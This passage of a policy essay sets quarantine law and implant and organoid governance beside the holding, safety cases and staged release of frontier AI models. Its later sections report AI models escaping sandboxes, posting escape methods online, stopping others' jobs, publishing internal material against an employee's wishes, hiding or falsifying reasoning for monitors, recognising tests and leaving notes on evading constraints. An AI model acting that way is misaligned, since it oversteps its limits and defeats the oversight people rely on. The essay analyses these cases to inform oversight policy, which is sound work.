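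A kidney patient who gives up a pig organ can survive on dialysis and could still infect others. The Alabama woman who received a pig kidney at NYU Langone in November 2024 had it removed the following April and went back to dialysis. She no longer needs the transplant doctors to survive, but under US guidance she would still be monitored, because a virus could have spread from the kidney to her before surgeons removed it. Denner argues that a patient who stops treatment also stops being a risk to others. This is right for a patient with a working transplanted heart, but not for one who survives and is already infected.

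A waiver would not solve this either. If she stopped attending, somebody would have to decide whether to send the police to collect a blood sample, and a waiver signed years earlier is a poor reason to do that when there is no sign she is infected. *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* proposes a better arrangement, in which protocols separate leaving the research from continuing clinical and public health responsibilities. The patient could then refuse the study's biopsies and questionnaires and still have access to infection checks. The sponsor and hospital would have to fund those checks before enrolling anyone, in case the sponsor later pulled out.

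Parents would consent to the transplant for a child, who might object as an adult, and nobody has settled what should happen then. Partners and housemates face some of the risk without having consented or joined the trial. Hawthorne and colleagues would educate these contacts, and test them only if they fell ill or the recipient proved to be infected. They would not let contacts veto the transplant, because that would give someone else control of the patient's treatment.

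### The law of human quarantine

Once there is real evidence that a patient is dangerous to others, governments can use quarantine law, whatever the patient agreed to. In the United States, most of this power belongs to the states. The federal government can act when people travel between states (42 CFR Part 70) or enter the country (42 CFR Part 71). Federal officials must reasonably believe that the person has, or has been exposed to, a disease on a list set by the President. The list includes plague, infectious tuberculosis and pandemic influenza but no pig retrovirus, so the President would have to issue a new executive order before federal officials could quarantine a recipient infected with one.

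Someone other than the official who issued a federal order confining a person must reassess it within 72 hours. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the reassessment must consider whether a less restrictive measure would protect the public. It ends in a written order to continue, change or lift the confinement. The person held can then ask for a medical review, see the records and submit evidence. CDC's *Control of Communicable Diseases* (2017), the rule that added several of these protections, also provides legal counsel to people who cannot afford it. The government must supply food, medical treatment and a means of communication.

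These reviews take place within the agency that ordered the confinement. A person who wants an independent judge has to petition a federal court.

International human rights law has stricter tests. In 1984, legal experts met in Siracusa, Sicily, to work out when a state may limit the rights in the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. Under the resulting Siracusa Principles, a restriction must have a basis in law, meet a pressing need, serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate to it. The state must use the least restrictive means that will work, and the person must be able to challenge the measure. The state must also justify the restriction, so a patient does not have to prove that he or she is safe. The principles are not binding in themselves, but courts and health agencies use them.

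Courts have applied similar tests. In October 2014, Maine tried to keep Kaci Hickox, a nurse who had treated Ebola patients in Sierra Leone, away from the public for the rest of a 21-day period. She had no symptoms, and people with Ebola are not infectious before symptoms begin. The judge found that the state had not shown by clear and convincing evidence that confinement was necessary. He ordered her to accept daily monitoring, report symptoms and coordinate her travel with health officials.

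A pig retrovirus might be harder to manage because the infection could last for life. The nearest precedent is *Enhorn v. Sweden*, a 2005 European Court of Human Rights case. Swedish courts had repeatedly extended an order to isolate a man with HIV, and he spent about a year and a half in a hospital against his will. The European court ruled that Sweden had violated his right to liberty because the authorities had not shown that they had tried milder measures and found them insufficient. A state could not easily justify locking up a healthy transplant recipient for decades when advice, testing and safer sex might control the risk.

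### Brain implants and faults in them

A company that wants to test a brain implant on Americans generally needs permission from the FDA and from an ethics board at each hospital. The FDA has 30 days to object to an application. In 2022 it turned down Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company. Reuters reported the following year that the agency's concerns had included the battery, wires that might move within the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue. Neuralink won approval in May 2023 and implanted its first patient in January 2024. Some of the implant's wires soon pulled out of his brain. The company adjusted its software instead of operating again, and recovered much of the lost performance.

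Since 2023, US law has required a plan for finding and fixing security flaws from anyone seeking approval for an implant that can connect to the internet. If a flaw turns up later, the maker usually announces a recall. An implant recall often means a repair or closer monitoring and does not have to involve surgery.

In the best-known example, the FDA announced a software fix in 2017 for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States, because someone nearby with the right equipment could have sent them commands. Nobody was known to have been harmed. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes, and the FDA advised against removing the devices. Abbott's earlier experience suggested that the update would make 0.003% of devices stop working completely, which would affect about 14 people if everyone had it. Doctors had to weigh the update's small known risk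 to each patient against an attack that might never happen.

### A hypothetical case: a fault that passes between implants

No implant is known to have passed a fault to another, so this case is invented. Suppose 2,000 people have the same model of implant for severe depression, and the implants exchange data by radio when they are close together. The implants of six people who attend one clinic develop the same fault and stimulate the brain at the wrong times. The maker suspects that the fault is spreading from implant to implant.

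Confining the six patients would fail the test of legality, because quarantine law covers communicable diseases, not software faults. The FDA can order a company to recall a product, but it cannot order a patient to stay at home or have brain surgery. A legislature would have to create that power first.

Necessity is also doubtful, because the clinic might have installed a bad update on all six. Engineers have an easier way to check than a doctor with a suspected virus does, and it doesn't involve the patients. They can copy the faulty software onto a spare implant, put it beside a clean one in a shielded room and see whether the fault spreads.

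Suppose the fault does cross between users, and an average patient comes close to two others before anyone notices it. If it passes on 30% of those occasions, R is 0.6, and each introduction leads to about 2.5 cases in total. That is too few to justify restricting 2,000 people. But a patient who attends a support group with 15 other users could pass the fault to four or five of them, so the clinic should close the group until the engineers have a fix.

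The least restrictive measure is to switch off the radio and leave the treatment running. If that works, patients can go wherever they like. If the fault can turn the radio back on, the authority would have reason to ask patients to keep away from other users, and perhaps, under a new law, to require it for a short time. Compulsory removal would still be very hard to defend, since distance would protect the other users just as well. Switching off the stimulation might also endanger a patient whose depression returned.

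Any order should expire unless the authority renews it with new evidence. The maker would hold most of that evidence and might prefer to blame patients or clinics, so the patients would need access to the device's logs and to an engineer who does not work for the maker.

### When the maker stops supporting an implant

A patient may lose an implant for reasons unrelated to danger to others. Second Sight, an American company, made a retinal implant that gave some blind people limited vision, and more than 350 people received one. The company stopped making it in 2019 and came close to bankruptcy the next year, leaving users with no reliable source of repairs. Autonomic Technologies, whose implant treated cluster headaches in more than 700 people, closed at about the same time.

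Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, lost her brain implant against her wishes. In 2010 she joined a trial of a NeuroVista implant that read her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely, so that she could take medicine or get somewhere safe. She came to feel that the device was part of her. When NeuroVista ran out of money, participants were advised to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy hers, without success, and she was the last in the trial to give it up. *How I Became Myself After Merging with a Computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) describes her case and asks whether such a removal might violate human rights.

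The medical argument for removing the implant was that, without a maker, there would be nobody to replace its battery or investigate a fault, and hardware left in the head can become infected. But the danger was mainly to Leggett, who was willing to accept it. A company could reduce this conflict by setting aside money for support before the trial starts, as ethicists propose for monitoring transplant patients.

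In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, the first global standard on the subject. It calls for explicit consent and for protection of mental privacy, meaning control over data that could reveal what someone thinks or feels. It advises against non-therapeutic use in children and warns employers against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. Governments do not have to follow it. If they do, anyone who monitors an implant for faults should, where possible, collect its battery and radio records instead of brain signals.

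### Living machines and brain organoids

Laboratories that build machines from living cells work under rules written for other kinds of work. In the United States, a biosafety committee reviews work with engineered genes at institutions that receive federal funding for it. Such rules applied when a Harvard team built a swimming artificial ray in 2016, because the team had genetically altered the ray's rat heart cells to respond to light. Xenobots made from unmodified frog cells fall outside laws triggered by genetic modification, including the EU's two directives, even though their behaviour is newer than that of many modified microbes.

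In *Ethics and Responsibility in Biohybrid Robotics Research* (2024), Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues raised wider concerns about how these machines might affect people and ecosystems, what happens when someone joins one to a human body, and whether some might deserve moral consideration. They called for a governance framework made for the field.

No regulator has a dedicated procedure for releasing a biohybrid outdoors, but regulators could adapt existing rules. Canada regulates plants according to whether they have new traits, however the breeder produced them. Under a similar rule for biohybrids, regulators would assess whether the machine can feed itself, persist or reproduce outdoors, and what its plastic or electronic parts leave behind when the cells die. Today's xenobots would probably raise little concern on the first three, since they live on stored yolk for a week or two and cannot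 replicate without people's help. Regulators could also adapt the US National Academies' 2016 recommendation that gene drive researchers move from the laboratory to the field in phases.

Brain organoids are unlikely to escape, and the dispute about them concerns harm to the organoid itself. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 human and mouse neurons in a flat culture had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. They called the cells sentient, using a definition based on responding to sensory input. Thirty researchers objected in a published reply that the experiment did not show sentience and that the word would mislead the public. Cortical Labs has since begun selling a computer that contains living human neurons, so groups that did not develop such cultures can now obtain them.

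Most specialists doubt that present organoids can feel anything. They are a few millimetres across and lack the structure and connections of a whole brain. In 2021, the National Academies concluded that awareness or pain was extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future, and the International Society for Stem Cell Research did not require special ethical review for ordinary organoid work in its guidelines. Both organizations said this could change as organoids became more complex.

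Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, would take precautions earlier. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he argues that researchers should not wait for proof of sentience, because an organoid cannot report pain and scientists disagree about which brain structures are needed to feel it. He would treat an organoid as a serious candidate for sentience if it had a working brainstem that regulated arousal and produced cycles of sleep and waking. This seems a reasonable threshold for special review, because almost all current research would fall below it.

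An organoid that met Birch's test could not be released, because it would die outside its incubator. The laboratory would have to keep it alive, destroy it or change the experiment, and no current law specifies who should decide.

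## How long to hold a system and what evidence should free it

Health officials base the length of a quarantine on how long an infection can stay hidden. The incubation period, the time between catching a disease and showing symptoms, varies from person to person. Epidemiologists collect cases with known exposure dates, estimate how the incubation period varies, and choose a quarantine long enough for nearly everyone who will fall ill to show symptoms before it ends. They count the quarantine from the last possible exposure.

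Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Stephen Lauer and colleagues estimated from 181 cases that half of the people who developed symptoms did so within about five days of infection, and 97.5% within 11.5 days. On cautious assumptions, a 14-day quarantine would miss about one in 100 of those who eventually fell ill. A longer quarantine would catch more of them but would also confine many healthy people for longer.

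Evidence can sometimes replace time in quarantine. Britain used to keep imported dogs in kennels for six months because rabies can take that long to appear. In 2000 it began to admit pets from certain countries without quarantine if they had a microchip, a rabies vaccination and a blood test showing that the vaccine had worked.

Nobody can set a holding period for an AI model the way Lauer's team did. There is no date of exposure, since a bad tendency could form at any point in training, and there are too few past cases to estimate a delay. Nothing develops in a stored model either, because its weights do not change. A dangerous tendency appears when something triggers it, which could happen in the first hour or never. Agents that keep notes between tasks change as the notes build up, which is some reason to watch them for longer, though nobody knows how much longer.

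### Anthropic's 14 days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that for 14 days after training ends on each new model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security research once the company has cleared it for internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reported that Amodei described the rule as an experiment.

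Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for models with significantly greater capabilities. A qualified agency could extend it substantially. He wants to stop AI models from building their own successors, which would build theirs in turn, with no human involved or able to follow what was happening. Models can't do this yet, but he thinks they may be able to soon.

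Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns patterns from a very large collection of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times reported that it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

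Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects it to have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the group's median estimates:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
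|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 months later, and nearly all white-collar work about 3.5–5 months later |

The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The figures for the waits are generous, since they assume that developers follow the rule throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the delays are modest because researchers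 keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their result does not independently support Lifland's, because any error in the shared model would affect both.

These forecasts estimate how much time a delay would give society as a whole, but not how much safer a single model becomes while its developer repairs thousands of security flaws. The six-week delay may have done more good by allowing time for those repairs.

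A harder objection is that outsiders cannot check any of it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to start. The post accepts that something was probably postponed, because Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

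The 14-day rule is even harder to verify, because Anthropic decides which work counts as exempt safety research. Such research is hard to separate from other work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for building the next one. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches found no commitment to have anyone check the 14 days or publish a log of how staff used the model.

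The objection is sound, and Anthropic could easily answer it by giving an outside evaluator the date training ended and a tamper-proof record of every job that used the model in the following two weeks. The evaluator could then examine a sample of the jobs that staff labelled as safety work. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

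### What two quiet weeks can show

Suppose a model has a fault that appears at random, on average once in 100 days of use. The chance of seeing it at least once in *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/100), so a developer that watched the model for 14 days would have about a 13% chance of seeing the fault.

The same reasoning shows which fault rates an uneventful wait can rule out. If a fault appears at an average rate of *r* per day, the chance of seeing none in *T* days is e^(−*rT*). Setting this chance to 5% gives *r* ≈ 3/*T*. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no faults.

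| Days watched | Chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 100 days | 95% upper bound on the rate after no events |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13% | 0.21 a day, or one every 5 days |
| 60 | 45% | 0.05 a day, or one every 20 days |
| 90 | 59% | 0.033 a day, or one every 30 days |
| 300 | 95% | 0.01 a day, or one every 100 days |

After 14 days without misbehavior, a developer can be confident only that the model misbehaves no more than about once every five days. A fault that appears once a week on average would not appear at all in two weeks about 14% of the time.

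Developers can gather evidence much faster by running many copies at once. A thousand copies running for 14 days give 14,000 copy-days of exposure. If the fault occurs independently in each copy an average of once every 100 days, developers should see it about 140 times. If it never appears, the upper bound on its rate falls to about one event in 4,700 copy-days.

That would be excellent evidence about a model that only a few people will use, but release also multiplies exposure. If customers ran a million copies, a fault occurring at that upper-bound rate would appear about 214 times a day. To show with the same confidence that it would appear less than once a day, the developer would need three million copy-days without the fault, or about 214,000 copies running for two weeks.

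Running more copies of a system doesn't help find a fault that appears only under conditions missing from the test. The expected number of sightings is the rate at which the fault appears under the condition, multiplied by the copy-days spent under it, so if the condition never arises, the expected number is zero. Anthropic's models reached other organisations' systems because someone had left a connection open by mistake. If the connection had been closed, ten times as many runs would not have shown how the models behaved on the open internet. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that a test measures behaviour only in the situations that evaluators chose, and that a model that recognises the test may behave differently elsewhere.

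A developer should list the conditions the model will face after release, such as real customers' accounts, other companies' agents and tasks lasting several days. For each condition, the developer should count the copy-days without an incident, where a copy-day is one copy running for one day. If the count for a condition is zero, the waiting period has provided no evidence about how the model behaves under it.

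Some evidence needs calendar time, because people have to collect and interpret it. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research ran from 12 August to 29 October, about 11 weeks. A study of that length would fit within Amodei's 90 days but not Anthropic's 14 days.

### The parts of a safety case

A developer who wants to release a contained model has to present the evidence in a form that a sceptic can challenge. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a release decision, it also helps to list the assumptions and remaining doubts separately, because they are easy to miss within the argument.

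The claim states the objective in a form that could turn out to be false. For example, "the model will not send customer data outside the company during this trial" is specific enough, but "the model is safe" is too vague. The setting, or scope, specifies who will use the model, for how long and with what access, and the claim applies only within it. The evidence includes test results and monitoring records, with an argument connecting each to the claim. The assumptions are what the argument needs but the evidence does not establish. Under remaining doubt, the developer lists what could still be wrong and what discovery would invalidate the case.

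A model needs a safety case before staff use it as well as before public release. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the harm that unreleased models can do to that of a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers.

Here is a short case for giving staff access to an imaginary model, M. All the figures are invented.

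| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the first month, the chance that M takes a seriously harmful action that nobody stops in time is below 5%. |
| Setting | 200 named engineers will run 60,000 sessions. M can edit the company's code and visit approved websites. It cannot reach its own weights, its monitors or the systems that train other models. |
| Evidence | M took no seriously harmful action in 300,000 test sessions that imitated this work. In separate drills, monitors and on-call staff stopped 950 of 1,000 harmful actions that testers had planted. |
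| Assumptions | M behaves with staff as it did in the tests. Monitors catch its own harmful actions as often as they catch planted ones. The limits on access hold. |
| Remaining doubt | M may have recognised some tests, and nobody has tested it alongside other agents. Any attempt to evade a monitor ends the trial and cancels the case. |

The 300,000 quiet sessions put the upper bound at about one harmful action in 100,000 sessions. In 60,000 sessions with staff, M would then attempt at most 0.6 harmful actions on average. If 5% of attempts get past the monitors and staff, the average number that get through is at most 0.03. The chance of at least one getting through is then at most about 3%, so the claim holds.

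If M behaves worse with real staff than in tests, and attempts harmful actions ten times as often, the chance of an unstopped harmful action rises to 26%. Doubling the number of test sessions would do little about this, because the weak point is the assumption that tests resemble real use. A reviewer with only a week should spend most of it checking that assumption.

OpenAI has invited outsiders to examine claims of this kind. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, will assess four of them over four months. The four claims are that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. There can be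 no direct evidence for the claim about internal use until employees have used the model. The developer can rely on the record of a similar earlier model, which is weaker evidence, or start with a handful of staff and write a new case before adding more.

### OpenAI's safety cases in 2026

OpenAI's safety case for the run that escaped on 20 September relied on a false assumption about internet access. But the case recorded that assumption, so investigators could see which part of the argument had failed.

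Eight days later, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wanted developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to the Indian Express, the guidelines say developers should keep unalterable records of what agents do and measure how often models recognise tests, with limits that block further progress. Alerts should reach a person on call and be able to pause the run automatically. The guidelines covered only this kind of training, not staff use or public release.

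OpenAI admitted that its safety cases were not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and attributed the shortfall to the complexity that emerges at each new level of AI capability. Under certification guidance for airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can't test directly for a rate that low, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how the failures could combine. A model's weights don't divide into parts with known failure rates, and a new model may fail in ways that its predecessor never did.

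Besides its safety reviews between stages, OpenAI evaluates during training and before deployment how easily monitors can detect a model's mistakes or unsafe actions. These evaluations matter for a safety case like M's because the measured success rate of monitors may not hold for a model that reveals less of its reasoning.

Testing has led OpenAI to cancel at least one release, that of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was worse than its predecessor at reporting honestly which actions it had taken and at asking the user's permission before continuing with tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the cancellation as a normal product decision, because users would not have liked the model. The case is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI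 would treat a model that customers wanted but its safety staff opposed.

### Who has to prove what

Evidence about frontier models is often inconclusive, and the outcome then depends on who has to prove what. American regulators have tried three ways of assigning this burden of proof for medicines and dietary supplements.

Companies can sell most supplements without approval, and the FDA must show that a supplement is unsafe before forcing it off the market. The best argument for releasing AI models on the same terms is that delay also harms people and nobody can prove that a model will never do damage. A model that could find and repair security flaws, for example, protects no one until it is released. If doubt alone were enough to hold a model, opponents could always raise another doubt. This rule suits products whose faults appear quickly and do limited harm. It has a serious defect for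 frontier models, because the developer that does the least to look for dangers will find the fewest and can release first.

New drugs, by contrast, have needed FDA approval since 1962, based on evidence from the manufacturer that they are safe and effective. The best argument for treating frontier models like drugs is that the developer can produce the evidence most easily, because it has the model, the records and the money, and has a strong reason to do so if release depends on that evidence. OpenAI proposed a version of this on 30 November, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, starting with proof that they could monitor the model well enough.

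It is hard to decide what counts as proof that a system is safe to release. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write requirements for a mandatory risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. There is no agreed test of a model's intentions comparable to a drug trial, which compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not.

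The release of Astra, the OpenAI model with dangerous hacking abilities, shows how much it matters who has the burden of proof. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra recognised tests about half the time and wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. The release was defensible if the testers had to show danger, but if OpenAI had to show safety, it should have held Astra until better tests existed. OpenAI had judged its protections against misuse to be sufficient, but that is a separate question from how the model itself would behave.

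Between 1938 and 1962, a new drug application in the United States took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Today, a trial of a brain implant can similarly begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The best argument for a fixed deadline is that it forces the reviewer to decide, so a system isn't held indefinitely because nobody wants responsibility for releasing it.

The 1938 rule depended on the reviewer using the 60 days well. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate, and each time the company had to start the 60 days again. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. A less stubborn reviewer could have let the 60 days run out, and the drug would have been approved automatically. Congress ended automatic approval in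 1962.

Anthropic's 14-day wait also ends on a set date, so its value as a check depends on whether someone can examine the model and object. Amodei's proposed law would be stronger because an agency could extend the wait.

Before a frontier model is first released more widely, its developer should have to show that it is safe, because the harm may be permanent and the developer has most of the evidence. A minimum wait would give reviewers time to work, but access should not widen when the wait ends unless there is a good safety case. Automatic release on a fixed date makes more sense for small updates to a model that has already passed, since reviewers could not study each one in depth.

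### Signs of a bad release decision

One warning sign is that the developer chose which test to report after seeing the results. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the developer runs ten independent tests and reports whichever looks best, it has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass to report. Developers can guard against this by writing down the tests and pass marks beforehand and publishing every result. Adding a test after a failure, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, is different because the model then has more to pass.

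Another bad sign is a deadline set by a product launch. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reported that David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its models. After leaving, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The dispute predates the 2026 models. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that OpenAI had made its safety reviews much shorter since GPT-4. The company's head of preparedness said that automation had helped it strike a good balance. Faster testing is not a bad sign in itself,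 but an outsider should ask whether a failed test on the last day would have delayed the launch.

A developer may also lower its standard because a competitor has released a less safe model. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. A rival's release can reduce the benefit of holding a model back, but it isn't evidence that the withheld model is safe. A company that relies on such a clause should record that it accepted more risk and why, instead of reporting that the model met its original standard.

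Approvals can also be applied beyond the conditions they were based on. A safety case written for 200 engineers may end up covering 20,000 employees, or evidence from one version may be used to support the release of the next. M's safety case would fail this way if the company ran 600,000 sessions in a month instead of 60,000. The chance of an unstopped harmful action would rise from 3% to 26%, even if M behaved exactly as it had in the tests.

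## Releasing in steps, and what can be taken back

A developer is less likely to use an approval to justify wider access than it covered if it widens access in steps and decides again before each one. The steps below are ordered from the easiest to undo to the last, which nobody can undo.

1. Isolated research: a few researchers run the model in a closed environment. If the containment holds, stopping the run ends the model's effects.
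2. Staff use: employees put the model to work on the company's own code, data and research. The company can cut off access within minutes, but the code that the model wrote stays in use until somebody finds and replaces it.
3. Vetted partners: selected organisations use the model under contract, on servers that the developer or its cloud suppliers control. The developer can close their accounts but can't take back what they have learned.
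4. Public access through the developer's servers: the developer can still change the filters, ban users or withdraw the model. By then, competitors may have trained their own models on its answers.
5. Public weights: anyone can download the model and run it. The developer can take nothing back.

Every step after isolated research is a release. Withdrawing access prevents further use but does not repair harm already done, so the number of people exposed matters as well as how quickly the developer can act.

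### Staff use as a release

Anthropic used to let its staff use a new model as soon as checks during training suggested it was ready. For Claude Mythos Preview, which had far stronger hacking skills than its predecessors, the company first kept the earliest usable version out of its agent tools for 24 hours while a small group tested it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Specialists ran about a dozen sets of checks in parallel. For example, they pressed the model to steal its own weights, which it refused to do, and replayed a week of real requests from staff. They found no sign of a consistent harmful goal. Research leaders approved the release to staff, who began using the model on 24 February 2026.

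The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single test job, it also stopped similar jobs belonging to everyone else. Another published internal technical material on a public website against the wishes of the employee it was working for. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to try to leave its sandbox and contact the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

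Anthropic blamed the short window and the difficulty of simulating long tasks. Limiting testing to a small group also meant that the model got less varied work than the whole staff would have given it. Some behaviour was too rare for a one-day review to catch. Clear cover-ups, for example, appeared in fewer than one in a million recorded coding sessions.

Staff use is therefore partly an experiment, and the developer should widen it gradually. For instance, the developer could start with a few dozen employees and no access to critical systems, and add people and permissions only after reviewing what happened.

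Some models never go beyond this step. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model for coding, agent work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in ability. A rule that applied only to public releases would not have required anyone to assess this model.

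### Keeping a dangerous model inside the company

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. They said some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for monitors. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

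OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The sources were anonymous, and Mills did not say what share of employees agreed with them, so the report doesn't show how common the view is. But neither company disputed the view in its reply, and it is consistent with the escapes both had already disclosed.

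Keeping a model in-house puts it out of reach of most criminals and lets the developer monitor every use. Outsiders can still benefit from its work. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and anyone can read the proof without access to the model. Some insiders would extend this arrangement by having companies sell products for business and science while keeping their most capable models in-house.

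But outsiders can't examine a model they don't know about. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that its long-running model had posted results on a public website, according to Transformer. Researchers inside a company also often work with versions that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, so a malicious employee or an intruder could get hold of a more dangerous model than any customer can use.

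An internal model may also shape its successors, and keeping it from customers doesn't prevent this. It could distort experiments or hide inconvenient results, and researchers might not notice because they don't know what the right results should be. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about how agents could escape the company's constraints. A model that generates training data could also pass on hidden traits, as the owl experiments showed.

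Secrecy also concentrates power. A company that keeps the best model for hacking or scientific research to itself gains an advantage over its competitors, and possibly over governments. Sharing the model with chosen partners reduces this problem but does not remove it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

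Some people argue that releasing even a misaligned model would be safer than using it in secret. They expect a disaster sooner or later if models keep improving and nobody solves alignment soon. An early disaster would involve a weaker model and so do less damage, and it might frighten the public into demanding action. They also worry that a hidden model could help build far more dangerous successors. They don't necessarily want companies to rush releases or weaken their controls, and they may concede that an alarmed public would not necessarily make better decisions.

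They are right that secrecy does harm, but releasing a model is a poor remedy. The company can still use the model to build the next one, and now has revenue from customers to fund that work. The public can also learn about a danger without being exposed to it. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach showed what an unreleased model could do without giving anyone access to it. Promptly disclosing internal models and incidents, and having outsiders test the models, would provide much of the same publicity at far lower risk.

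### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and turn them into working attacks. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company would wait until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, and the company still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have blocked the release.

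Instead, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 other launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 additional organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for it.

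According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries on 2 June. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

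The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then, but fixes lagged behind. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed in April, and in June Anthropic still described checking and patching as the bottleneck. Within weeks of the announcement, Just Security noted reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos despite the restricted release. Each additional partner brings more accounts that someone could misuse. The developer can close those accounts, but it can't delete stolen weights.

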